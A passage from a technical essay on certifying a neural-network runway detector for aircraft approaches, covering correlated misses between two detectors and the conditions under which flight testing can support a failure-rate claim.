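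Replacing the monitor with a second detector raises a similar problem. Zouzou and colleagues compared how well the boxes from YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 fit the runway in each image and found no clear correlation, which is mildly encouraging. But their comparison mostly concerns small differences between good boxes, and the two detectors could still miss the same runway in glare. If each detector misses the runway on 1 approach in 1,000, and all these misses occur in the most difficult 1% of approaches, then each detector misses the runway on 1 in 10 of the difficult approaches. Even if their misses there are independent, both miss it on 1 in 100 of the difficult approaches, or 1 approach in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the 1 in a million obtained by multiplying the two average rates.

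### Conditions for a claim that testing can support

Testing could support a claim such as this one: at 200 listed airports, in stated light and weather, the network makes a dangerous position error on fewer than 1 approach in 1,000. That takes 3,000 clean approaches. In Florida, Daedalean and the FAA flew about eighteen in one day, and at that pace the test would take 167 days of flying. The claim holds only under the following conditions:

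1. The domain is bounded, and the engineers test every airport on the list. If the claim extended to other airports, each airport would count as one trial, and even 200 clean ones would leave up to 1.5% of airports with failures.
2. The operational profile is known, and the test approaches follow it. Otherwise the engineers have to reweight them, which can reduce thousands of poses to a handful.
3. The trials are independent. Fifteen approaches at each airport, on fifteen different days, come much closer to this than fifteen in one afternoon or thousands of images from one approach.
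4. Real approaches validate any synthetic images that count towards the claim. The mismatch $g$ adds directly to the failure rate, so it also has to be well below 1 in 1,000.
5. The aircraft enforces the limits of the domain by switching the system off outside them. Any approach that continues beyond the tested conditions has an unknown failure rate, and the bound has to count it as a failure.
6. The target applies to the network and not to the whole aircraft. With two-hour flights, the combination of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 gives one undetected error per 20 million flight hours, 50 times the rate that regulators allow for a catastrophic failure. A further safeguard would have to catch 98% of the remaining errors, and the developer would have to show that it does not share their causes.
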